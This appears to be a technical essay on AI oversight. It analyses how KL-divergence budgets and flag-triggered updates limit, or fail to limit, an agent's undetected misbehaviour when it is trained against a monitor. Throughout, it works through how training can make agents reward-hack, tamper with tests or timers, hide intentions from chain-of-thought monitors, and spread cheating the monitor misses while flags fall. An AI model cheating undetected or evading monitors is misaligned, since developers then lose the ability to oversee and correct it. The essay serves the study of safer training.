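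In practice, *K* should grow like ln(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one moves the model further from the original without any more information to guide it. If *p* is 1% and the proxy has learned from 10,000 comparisons, the data supports a budget of about 5.3 nats. With a million comparisons, it supports about 9.9 nats. A hundred times more data therefore adds only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and raises the limit on the gain by 37%.

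To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward its picks reached at any number of answers.

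The square root of ln *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks when the comparisons were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, √*M* explained 80% and *M* only 57%. Plain ln *M* did almost as well as the predicted square root for the smallest proxy, and slightly better once there was noise, but clearly worse for the larger proxies without noise. These results are strong evidence for very slow growth, but weaker evidence for the exact square root.

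The fits concern the height of the peak, while the rule about *K* concerns its location, so the rule depends more on the theory. The experiment also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training it. The theory limits the gain but doesn't predict a fall, because the proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate is never harmful on average. Real proxies are worse estimates, which is why the gold reward can fall. The value ln(*pM*) is best read as the point beyond which more KL has no expected benefit, though harm may start earlier.

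### From reward models to monitors

In the theory above, a better answer is always possible because a normal distribution has no maximum. A flag is a yes/no verdict, so an unflagged run can't improve any further by that measure. For a monitor trained on 10,000 comparisons, with *p* at 1%, the rule would allow about 5.3 nats. That is nearly 400 times the minimum of 0.014 nats needed to remove every flag in the example system. The curves are also least reliable at such small distances. A company that based its budget on reward-model research would probably set it far too high.

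An advantage of plain flags is that the gold reward can't start to fall when best-of-*n* selects on flags alone. Once every task has an unflagged attempt, the choice among unflagged attempts is random, so the chosen runs misbehave about 0.1% of the time, the same rate as unflagged runs before selection. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each update builds on the last and the task reward keeps reinforcing whichever unflagged behaviour scores best.

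A monitor may learn from labels ("misbehaviour" or "fine") instead of comparisons. A label covers one run and a comparison covers two, so repeating the proof with *M* labels gives ln(1 + *pM*), which is lower by at most 0.7 nats. The rarity of misbehaviour matters more. A random sample of 10,000 runs from the example system contains only about 100 misbehaving ones. If the monitor learns about misbehaviour almost entirely from the labels on those runs, the effective amount of data is 100 times smaller, and the budget falls by up to 4.6 nats. Many monitors are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, so they have no *M* to count.

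The biggest problem is that the theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, while a monitor's mistakes tend to cluster around particular tricks. Suppose the company ranks attempts by the monitor's suspicion score instead of using plain flags, and one kind of cheating, which the agent produces once in 10,000 runs, always gets the lowest score. Best-of-*n* will then select it whenever it appears among the *n* attempts.

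| Attempts per task | KL (nats) | Chosen runs with this kind of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% |

If the scores are otherwise accurate, the selection removes other misbehaviour, so a few attempts per task make the agent better. By 100 attempts, this one trick is as common as all misbehaviour was at the start, and the monitor flags none of it. A budget of 5.3 nats would allow about 540 attempts, and the agent would then cheat undetected in about 5% of runs, roughly 50 times the original undetected rate. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the position of the peak depends almost entirely on how common the trick was to begin with, so a company can't work it out from its monitor's accuracy or the size of its training set.

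Most of these experiments use single answers to single prompts, which also limits how far a company can apply the results to long agent runs. Small changes in wording add up over such a run, so a peak at 20 nats for a chatbot has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward has heavy tails, no KL cap is tight enough to guarantee that a higher score reflects better behaviour. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

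Suppose the original model has a 1/*t*³ chance of getting a proxy reward above *t*. Training could raise the average reward by about 10 by making the model score 1,000 in 1% of runs. The original model scored that high once in a billion runs, so such scores have become 10 million times more common, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.01 × ln(10⁷), or 0.16 nats. Training could also raise the average by about 10 by making the model score a million in one run in 100,000. The KL divergence is then only 0.0003 nats, because the smaller share of runs more than offsets the greater rarity of the score. The divergence approaches zero as the high scores become still rarer and more extreme.

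Now suppose the reward has a light tail, with probability *e*⁻ᵗ of exceeding *t*. The same increase takes about 10 nats of KL whether the model scores 1,000 or a million, because runs become exponentially rarer as reward rises. In this case, a KL cap does limit how far the average reward can rise.

If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the model can reach an enormous average reward without becoming any more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The cap still keeps most of the model's behaviour close to the original, but it no longer ensures that a higher reward reflects a more useful model. The theorem shows only that such models exist within any cap, and whether training would find one depends on how the model is trained.

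The reward models they tested probably didn't have heavy tails. Rewards for text from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, although the results for strings of random tokens were less clear for one of the models. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, using an optimization method. Producing the best string 1% of the time, which takes the 13 nats mentioned earlier, would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A stronger search might have found a string with a higher reward.

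Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of those conditions must have failed in their experiments. Most likely, the errors weren't independent, and the answers the proxy overrated most were often bad ones. Errors of this kind are also the main worry about monitors.

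A yes/no flag at least avoids the problem of heavy tails. The penalty for a run is either zero or λ, so even a model that avoided every flag in the example system would gain only 1.395% of λ per run on average. With an unlimited reward, a model can gain by hacking more often or by making each hack more extreme, but flags rule out the second option because no run can do better than being unflagged. To gain much, the model has to change a noticeable share of its flagged runs, which requires a minimum amount of KL divergence.

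A company could easily lose this protection by accident. A classifier's probability of misbehaviour lies between 0 and 1, but many classifiers also produce raw log-odds, which have no limit, and the company might train on those instead. The task reward can also have a heavy tail even if the penalty doesn't. For example, an agent rewarded in proportion to how much it speeds up a program might tamper with the timer and record a millionfold speed-up. A fixed penalty for being flagged would be trivial compared with the reward for that.

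Limiting the reward also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A plain flag likewise carries the same penalty for deleting a customer's database as for skipping a test. The company could make the penalty proportional to the damage, but damage may have a heavy tail, in which case the scores would again be unlimited. Even with a limited penalty, the average harm per run can rise a lot within a small KL budget if a few runs cause most of the harm.

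### When there are too many outcomes to check

The problem gets worse as an agent becomes able to bring about more kinds of outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that understands its environment and fully optimizes a proxy reward for outcomes. It defines catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment or goal, and so mostly achieves nothing. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do much worse than that because it can change much more.

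To avoid catastrophe, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. In bits, the minimum is

(1/*a*) × KL(safe ‖ arbitrary)

The KL term compares two weighted coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the lowest acceptable average reward, and the other with probability roughly equal to the reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal. The term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The number *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If *a* is small, the designer has to specify about 1/*a* safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible.

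If the two coins come up heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The example monitor's verdicts provide at most about 5,600 bits of information a day about real misbehaviour, so collecting 4 million would take about two years. These inputs are illustrative, and Marklund and colleagues suggest the real requirement could be much larger.

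The calculation assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other. That assumption is far too pessimistic for modern language models, which can recognize many kinds of misbehaviour they have never seen labelled. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The requirement can still be huge if the outcomes in a group tend to be either all achievable or all impossible.

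Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. As long as some of the ignorant agent's options really are better than others, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure will do better than the ignorant agent, however little information the designer can provide. They measure pressure by how freely the agent can move away from its starting behaviour in KL terms, so the result supports budgets in principle. It doesn't help much in choosing one, because the theorem doesn't locate the right level and it assumes the designer can pick a suitable proxy, while a company has to work with the monitor it has.

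Both theorems assume that the proxy is fixed before the agent starts to learn about its environment. Updating the proxy as the agent acts might reduce the information needed at the start, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when that would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Flag-triggered updates resemble this remedy only if people also correct the monitor along the way, because new flags from an unchanged monitor apply the same proxy to more runs.

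## From a divergence budget to a bound on undetected misbehaviour

How many nats of optimization a company should allow against its monitor depends on how common the monitor's blind spots were before training, so the company can't work out the number from reward-model experiments. A simple inequality uses that starting rate to bound how common any behaviour can become within a given KL divergence, whatever training method the company uses.

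### The rare-event bound

Let *p* be the undetected misbehaviour rate in the reference model and *q* the rate after training. The KL divergence of the updated model from the reference model is then at least

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

This is the same formula that gave the minimum KL for removing flags, applied to a different event. A company that knows *p* and the KL can solve it for the largest possible *q*.

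The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that discarding detail never makes two sources easier to tell apart. Here the sources are the updated model and the reference model, and KL divergence is the average evidence in one of the updated model's runs that the run came from that model and not from the reference model. The formula gives the average evidence that remains when we know only whether each run was undetected misbehaviour, so the KL divergence between full runs can't be smaller.

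*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for a rare event that developers want, a correct answer to a hard maths problem. There, the bound gives the least distance the model has to move to solve the problem reliably. Applied to misbehaviour, the bound protects developers, because a model that moves less than this distance can't misbehave reliably. For the example system, with its starting rate of 0.1%, the bound gives the following protection.

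| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible undetected misbehaviour rate | Runs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.0004 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | about 800 |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 22% | about 22,000 |
| 6.9 | 100% | 100,000 |

The protection is weak because few runs have to change. When the rate of undetected misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%, each undetected misbehaving run becomes ten times more likely. Each such run contributes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but they make up only one run in a hundred. Training can reach the figures in the table by making all undetected misbehaving runs more likely by one common factor and all other runs less likely by another.

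Averaging over tasks doesn't weaken the bound. If both models receive the same mix of tasks, the average KL over tasks equals the KL between their distributions over complete records of task and run. Aouad and colleagues use the same step to turn a budget into a limit on reward. The KL must be the total for a run, not the average per token.

A more serious condition is that whether the monitor fires must depend only on the model's output. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) distinguishes traits of a model's output from traits of its internal activity. A given piece of text is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it, but the internal activity behind the text can change from version to version. If the monitor is a probe, an update could therefore leave every output as likely as before, for a KL of zero, and still stop the probe from firing.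 The undetected rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the bound would offer no protection. A company could restore the guarantee by running the probe on a frozen copy of the reference model as it reads the new model's text.

### Filtering compared with the worst case

Discarding the flagged runs uses 0.014 nats of the divergence budget in the ideal case and makes every remaining run slightly more likely. The rate of undetected misbehaviour therefore rises from 0.1% to 0.1014%, or by about one run a day. For the same divergence, the bound allows a rate of about 1%, or 1,000 runs a day.

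That worst case wouldn't look like a successful update, because the monitor would still flag about 1,380 runs a day. Removing the correct flags through evasion takes slightly more KL. Turning all the flagged misbehaviour into good behaviour takes at least 0.009 nats, while turning it all into undetected misbehaviour takes at least 0.023. A budget between those figures would in principle permit the good outcome and rule out the bad one, but the gap is far too narrow to use because small changes in wording can add tens of nats over a long run.

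The 0.1014% figure also assumes that the company can discard flagged runs without repeating the tasks, but a deployed agent still has to complete them. Suppose all the misbehaviour occurs on about 1.1% of tasks, on which the agent cheats 90% of the time, and the company repeats each task until it gets an unflagged attempt. The monitor removes most of the cheating on those tasks, but so few attempts are honest that nearly half of the unflagged ones are still cheating. The undetected rate across all tasks rises to about 0.53%, with a divergence of about 0.023 nats.

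Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern when human experts checked mathematical answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Among problems where two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. The figure was 49% where the first accepted answer came between the fifth and eighth attempts, so an output that passes after many failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once.

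Baker and colleagues compared filtering with training against the monitor. They took a coding agent trained without the monitor and let it retry each task, up to 32 times, until the monitor of its chain of thought accepted an attempt. Early in training, this agent cheated as often as one trained against the monitor. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly in the agent trained against the monitor, while it stayed low among the accepted attempts of the other agent. By the middle of training, however, the agent trained without the monitor often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

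Baker and colleagues explain that the difference arises because filtering leaves the good and bad runs that pass in their original proportions, while reinforcement learning lets the proportions shift towards whatever is easier to learn and earns more reward.

### How task reward moves the rate

How far the proportions shift depends on which runs an update makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in any output trait equals its covariance with the factor by which the update multiplies each run's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a yes/no trait such as undetected misbehaviour, it reduces to

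*q* = *p* × (average factor for runs with the trait)

In the ideal filtering case the factor is 1.014, and in the worst case at the same cost it is about 10.

Training can reinforce a trait that the reward doesn't target. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question included a hint from a supposed user. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Following hints was correlated with answering correctly, so training reinforced both. The researchers call this trait hitchhiking. Task reward can reinforce undetected cheating in the same way whenever the cheating helps the agent pass.

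A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, considers a model that can honestly complete 80% of its tasks but can always pass by cheating. Honest work then earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. Give the example system those rewards and subtract 1 for any flagged run. Training that balances reward against a KL penalty, if it finds the best balance, multiplies the frequency of each kind of run by

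*e*^(*s* × reward)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The number *s* is the strength of the training, and rises as the developer makes the KL penalty lighter.

| Training strength *s* | KL (nats) | Flags per day | Undetected misbehaviour rate | Worst case at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,395 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.014 | about 20 | 0.28% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.022 | fewer than 1 | 0.74% | 1.3% |
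| 20 | 0.17 | 0 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 1.4 | 0 | 29% | 29% |

By *s* = 5, almost no flags remain, at about the same KL as filtering, and the undetected rate has nearly tripled. Avoiding flags can then add little more reward. The only other way to raise the reward is to replace honest work with undetected cheating, so nearly all further KL comes from that, and the undetected rate approaches the worst case.

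Training doesn't raise the undetected rate if honest work is rewarded at least as much as undetected cheating. If both had a reward of 1, the rate would stay at about 0.1014% however strong the training. If honest work had a reward of 1 and undetected cheating 0.8, the rate would fall to about 0.002% at *s* = 20. The worst case is therefore realistic mainly on tasks that the agent can't complete honestly, or can complete honestly only with much more effort. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses the unfavourable case in its experiments, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

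Real training takes a less direct path than this formula describes. In Geodesic's simulations, a model that rarely cheats at the start first learns to do the tasks honestly, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. With enough further training, it still moves to cheating. Chance also matters when each update uses few runs, since an early lucky attempt at cheating can start a self-reinforcing rise in cheating. When two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, the one that starts out more common extends its lead, which favours honesty in the example system by nearly a thousand to one.

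### How the update generalizes

The calculation assumes that penalizing caught misbehaviour has no direct effect on missed misbehaviour. In a real model the same weights produce both, so an agent penalized for rewriting tests might cheat less in every form, or it might learn to leave suspicious remarks out of its reasoning. If it hides its intentions, the undetected rate could rise even where cheating earns no more reward than honest work.

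The training data may not determine which of these happens. Geodesic gives a toy example with two motivations that lead to identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Simulated models that started with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable training curves, but only those that started with more of the good motivation behaved well outside training. Geodesic presents this as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about real language models.

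The training method also affects how far the model moves. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when many solutions to a task earn full reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Fine-tuning on examples from elsewhere can move the model much further. In a simplified image-recognition task, fine-tuning on examples chosen to minimize KL moved the model even less than reinforcement learning did. For flagged runs, this suggests that corrections sampled from the agent's own good attempts will move it less than corrections written by people or by another model.

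This tendency is some reason to expect real updates to be closer to filtering than to the worst case, but it only applies among solutions that earn the same reward. When undetected cheating earns more than honest work, the tendency to stay close to the original model gives no reason to expect honest work.

### Why task reward belongs in the budget

Flags determine which way the model changes, because visible cheating no longer raises its reward. Task reward then drives much of the shift towards the cheating that remains. In the table above, removing nearly all the flags took 0.014 nats of divergence, and task reward accounted for almost all of the next 1.4 nats. A budget counted in flags would have recorded almost none of that later change, because the monitor was raising fewer than one flag a day.

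Keeping flags out of ordinary training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company trains the same agent at *s* = 20 on task reward alone, with no penalty for flags. The agent then cheats in 36% of runs and the monitor misses a tenth of those, so the undetected rate is 3.6%. In response to 32,000 correct flags a day, the company makes one flag-triggered update, which in the ideal case removes the flagged runs and leaves the rest in proportion. The undetected rate is now 5.3%, the same as it would have been with a penalty throughout. A budget that counted only flag-triggered updates would record a single update, even though most of the growth in undetected cheating happened before it.

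The separate approach still helps, because the flood of flags warns the company and gives it a chance to fix the tasks that reward cheating. But the approach doesn't reduce the pressure that the budget is supposed to measure, so a budget should cover all the training since a fixed reference model, whatever prompted it.

That reference model has to be separate from the one the training program uses. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a common kind of training with a KL penalty, in which the penalty eventually grows so large that the model almost stops improving. The paper deals with this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. That may be good for performance, but it sets the measured KL back to zero without undoing any of the change in the model.

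### Is the bound too strict to use?

Counting all training strengthens the objection that the budget is too small to be practical. To guarantee that the undetected rate no more than doubles, the company would have to stay within 0.0004 nats. Even perfect filtering uses about 36 times as much, so no update that removed the flags could stay within the budget. Real training also moves models much further than that. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe even a budget of 10 nats for a whole conversation as fairly tight, but with a starting rate of 0.1%, the bound rules out nothing once the budget exceeds 6.9 nats.

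The bound is too strict to use as a limit on actual updates. It is more useful for identifying which starting rates are dangerous. The company chooses a budget and the highest rate it could tolerate, then solves the formula for *p*, the starting rate above which a kind of misbehaviour could exceed that limit. It can apply this threshold to each kind of misbehaviour separately. With a tolerance of 1%, the thresholds are as follows.

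| KL budget (nats) | Starting rates that could reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.014 | above about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.02 | above about 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.05 | above about 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.1 | above about 1 in 6 million |

With a budget of 0.02 nats, a trick that the agent uses undetected once in 1,000 runs needs attention before training starts, while one it uses once in 10,000 runs can't rise to 1% of runs. The threshold for attention falls very quickly as the budget grows. At 0.1 nats, behaviour that the example system would show about once in two months needs attention, and at 1 nat, practically everything the model could do needs it. The reply to the objection therefore works only for small budgets.

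The starting rate also has to be the reference model's own, because an estimate based on how people behave can be far too low. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. With 10 nats, it moved partway towards silence. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, and staying silent after that added little more. Longer conversations with the same total budget were no less silent.

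Ten nats of divergence is enough to raise the probability of something from about 1 in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations people might collect for training would contain such a teacher. They argue that a model trained to predict people still assigns some probability to simple behaviour that people never show, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies that behaviour. So even if a company's training data contains no examples of a kind of evasion, the company can't assume that it is safely rare.

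A high enough starting rate makes a rise possible, but the model still has to produce the behaviour during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

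Those figures don't give a general threshold, because the models differed in more than their starting rates. A live system also has far more chances to find a rare behaviour. The example agent misbehaves undetected 100 times a day at a rate of only 0.1%, and each of those runs can be rewarded. Clay and colleagues found that giving partial credit for near misses can teach a model a behaviour whose starting rate is negligible. Training on a monitor's suspicion scores gives this kind of partial credit, so a company that does so has less reason to treat rare kinds of evasion as safe than one that trains on plain flags.

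## How repeated small updates add up

An agent on Composer's five-hour cycle could go through more than 1,700 updates in a year. Suppose the company behind the example system caps each update at 0.001 nats, a small fraction of the 0.014 nats needed to remove every flag. Each version would then be close to the one before it, but the latest version may still be far from the reference model. How far depends on whether the updates push in the same direction.

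### Why direction matters

Write *g* for the amount by which an update changes the log probability of an output. When the changes are small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of *g* across the model's outputs. An update twice as large therefore has four times the KL, as if KL were a squared distance. When one update follows another, their changes add, and the total is

½ Var(*g*₁ + *g*₂) = ½ Var(*g*₁) + ½ Var(*g*₂) + Cov(*g*₁, *g*₂)

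The covariance is positive if both updates make the same runs more likely, zero if they affect unrelated kinds of run, and negative if the second partly undoes the first.

After *N* updates of ε nats each, the total is about *N*ε if the directions are unrelated and *N*²ε if they are all the same. Thirty updates of 0.001 nats give 0.03 nats in one case and 0.9 nats in the other. Even slight agreement matters. If every pair of updates has a correlation of ρ, the total is about

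*N*ε + *N*(*N* − 1)ρε

If ρ is 0.1, the total is 0.12 nats after 30 updates and 1.1 nats after 100, whereas 100 unrelated updates would use only 0.1 nats.

The squared rule is an approximation, and the true total can exceed it. It works well for small changes to normal distributions. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) gives a maximum of about 0.0041 nats for two steps of 0.001 nats, compared with 0.004 under the rule. But the rule can fail badly for rare behaviour, which contributes more to the variance as it becomes more common. If each of the 30 updates used its whole 0.001 nats to raise undetected misbehaviour, the example system's rate could go from 0.1% to about 41%, which is 2.1 nats from the reference model.

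The rule is guaranteed to hold under a stricter measure. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight than KL to outputs whose probability has risen sharply. It proves that if each of *k* steps stays within a limit for every member of the family, the total stays within *k*² times that limit. A company would struggle to use this result because it would have to know how an update affects outputs too rare to appear in any sample.

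### Do real updates point the same way?

In reinforcement learning, repeated small updates often seem to move the model in the same direction. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, which is what steps in a single direction would produce. This happened even though their algorithm discouraged large steps.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that the model moves along it at a steady rate. The pattern held across eight models and seven training algorithms. This regularity let them extrapolate the final update from a short early stretch of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

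Those experiments used ordinary training for reasoning, without a monitor. Updates against an unchanged monitor are probably similar to one another, since every batch of flags reflects the same judgements about what looks bad. They would be less similar if the flags were for a different trick each week. The effect of the flags also fades as they become rarer, but the effect of task reward does not.

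### How an evasive behaviour spreads

A simple model of the spread uses odds, the ratio of evasive runs to all other runs. Suppose that each update multiplies the odds by *e*^(ηΔ), where Δ is how much more reward evasive cheating earns than honest work and η is the strength of one update. If the share of evasive runs starts at *p*, then after *N* updates the share *q* satisfies

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *N*ηΔ

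so the logarithm of the odds grows in a straight line. This is the earlier balance between reward and a KL penalty, struck afresh at each update, and the training strength *s* from that example is *N* times η. There, undetected cheating earned 1 and honest work 0.8, so Δ is 0.2. If η is 0.25, ηΔ is 0.05. A share of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, and evasive cheating reaches half of all runs after 6.9/0.05, or about 138 updates.

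| Evasive share of runs | Updates needed | At one every five hours | At one a day | At one a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 10 days | 46 days | 11 months |
| 10% | 94 | 20 days | 3 months | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 138 | 29 days | 4.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 182 | 38 days | 6 months | 3.5 years |

Updating half as often doubles all of these times but leaves the number of updates unchanged.

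The early growth is hard to see. The share rises by about 5% per update, so one update would take the example system from 100 undetected misbehaving runs a day to 105. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10 from day to day, and the company doesn't have the count anyway. It does have the flags, and the drop in flags looks like a great improvement. Under the same rewards, correct flags fall from 900 a day to about two after 30 updates, while undetected misbehaviour rises to about 450 runs a day. If the company updates only in response to flags, the growth more or less stops there. If it keeps training on task reward, the other 108 updates follow with almost no flags.

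OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across the steps of a training run to spot emerging behaviour. In this example, a chart of those flags would show only the improvement.

A cap on each update wouldn't help here either. If we count only the change in evasive cheating, the first update has a KL of about a millionth of a nat, and even the last has only 0.0003 nats, so all 138 updates fit under a cap of 0.001 nats. Their KLs add up to about 0.0125 nats, but the final model's KL from the reference model is 2.8 nats, more than 200 times that sum. A company that tracked its budget by adding up the KL of each update would think it had used far less than it had.

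The prediction depends heavily on ηΔ. Doubling it halves the number of updates to 69, whereas making the behaviour ten times rarer at the start adds only 46. The company could estimate *e*^(ηΔ) for a past update with the method of Soubki and colleagues, who compute the probabilities of the same outputs under the model before and after an update. The ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over known evasive runs, is the factor by which the update made such runs more common. When the researchers tracked features of a model's internal activity in this way, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The ratios would be much noisier for long agent runs. The researchers also stress that their equation accounts for past changes and can't forecast the next ones without further assumptions. The prediction here relies on the strong assumption that ηΔ stays constant.

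### When growth speeds up or stalls

Ordinary reinforcement learning may be much slower to increase a rare behaviour. In one of the simulations by Soubki and colleagues, each possible action has its own adjustable score, and training provides information about an action only when the model samples it. An action that the model never takes therefore can't spread, and one that it takes once in 1,000 attempts gets, on average, about a thousandth of the push. If the log-odds grew by 0.05 × *q*(1 − *q*) at each update instead of by 0.05, evasive cheating would need about 20,000 updates to reach half of runs, and it would still be rare for nearly all of that time.

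A language model's behaviours share weights instead of each having a separate score, so what the model learns on one task can carry over to others. *Physics of RL* (2026), a blog post, builds a toy model based on this. It divides runs into those where the language model reasons about how to get reward and those where it simply does the task. Each kind of run has its own average reward, which rises faster the more often the model produces that kind. On a single task, reward-seeking can take over if it earns more from the start or improves fast enough to overtake simply doing the task.

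When training covers many tasks, more variety favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers across tasks and the skills for individual tasks don't. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. The post warns against taking the details seriously, and several of its assumptions are clearly unrealistic, such as that practice at one kind of run never helps with the other. But it says the analysis could apply to other patterns of reasoning that are rewarded across enough of the training. Evading a monitor used on every task could be one of them, since a single trick might work everywhere, while the difficulties of honest work differ from task to task.

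The toy model also shows why Δ may not stay constant. Suppose the example agent gets better at honest work, and its reward gap shrinks by 2% with every update. The log-odds of evasive cheating can then rise by at most 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, however long training continues, and the share levels off at about 1.2%. If the agent gets better at evasion instead, the gap may widen, and the estimate of 138 updates would then be too high. Improving the agent's honest performance, or removing tasks it can't do honestly, may therefore reduce evasive cheating more than a tighter limit on updates would.

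Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training setups. It too predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks.

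*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence of this build-up in a production run. It examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. Four points from one run are too few to show whether the log-odds grew linearly, but they suggest that a disposition can strengthen over a whole run.

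### What each control limits

The controls have very different effects in the odds model. The table below covers 140 days, with one update a day unless stated otherwise and ηΔ = 0.05. It counts only changes in evasive cheating.

| Control | Updates made | Highest undetected rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 52% |
| Cap of 0.001 nats on each update | 140 | 52% |
| Update every second day, same strength | 70 | 3.2% |
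| Update every second day, twice the strength | 70 | 52% |
| Cap of 0.1 nats from the reference model | about 73 | 3.7% |
| Return to the reference model after every 30 updates | 140 | 0.45% |

The cap measured from a fixed reference model is the only one of these that doesn't depend on the odds model being right. It limits the undetected rate to 3.7% whatever the number, order or direction of the updates. Any other change to the model also counts toward the 0.1 nats, so in practice training would have to stop much sooner. A KL penalty in the reward can't replace the cap, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

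A cap on each update limits how much a single update can change the model. In the worst case, one update of 0.001 nats could raise the example system's undetected rate from 0.1% to about 0.27%. The cap is useful mainly if the company audits the model between updates.

Batching flags into fewer updates helps only if the updates don't get stronger to compensate, as the two rows for updating every second day show. Part of any update depends on which runs happened to be in the batch, and the rest depends on what the monitor consistently rewards and punishes. A bigger batch averages out the random part, which reduces KL somewhat, but it leaves the consistent part, and only the consistent part builds up with the square of *N*. Delay is also a problem when it leaves the company training on runs from an outdated version of the model.

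Using fewer flags limits how much the updates can reveal about the monitor, but a cap on the number of flags takes effect either very early or hardly at all. If each daily update used that day's flags, and the agent responded as the odds model predicts, the example system would use about 7,200 flags in total, more than half of them in the first four updates. After 30 updates, there would be almost no flags left for a cap to limit.

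Another option is to train on a random sample of the flags. This amounts to a lighter penalty, and the same kinds of cheating still evade the monitor because its blind spots are the same in every sample. If the company penalizes only one flagged run in ten, flagged cheating earns 0.9 on average against 0.8 for honest work, so training would encourage cheating that the monitor flags. With these rewards, the company has to penalize more than a fifth of flagged runs for honest work to earn more. If training discards flagged runs or rescales its updates to a standard size, the effect of sampling is harder to predict, and the company would have to measure it.

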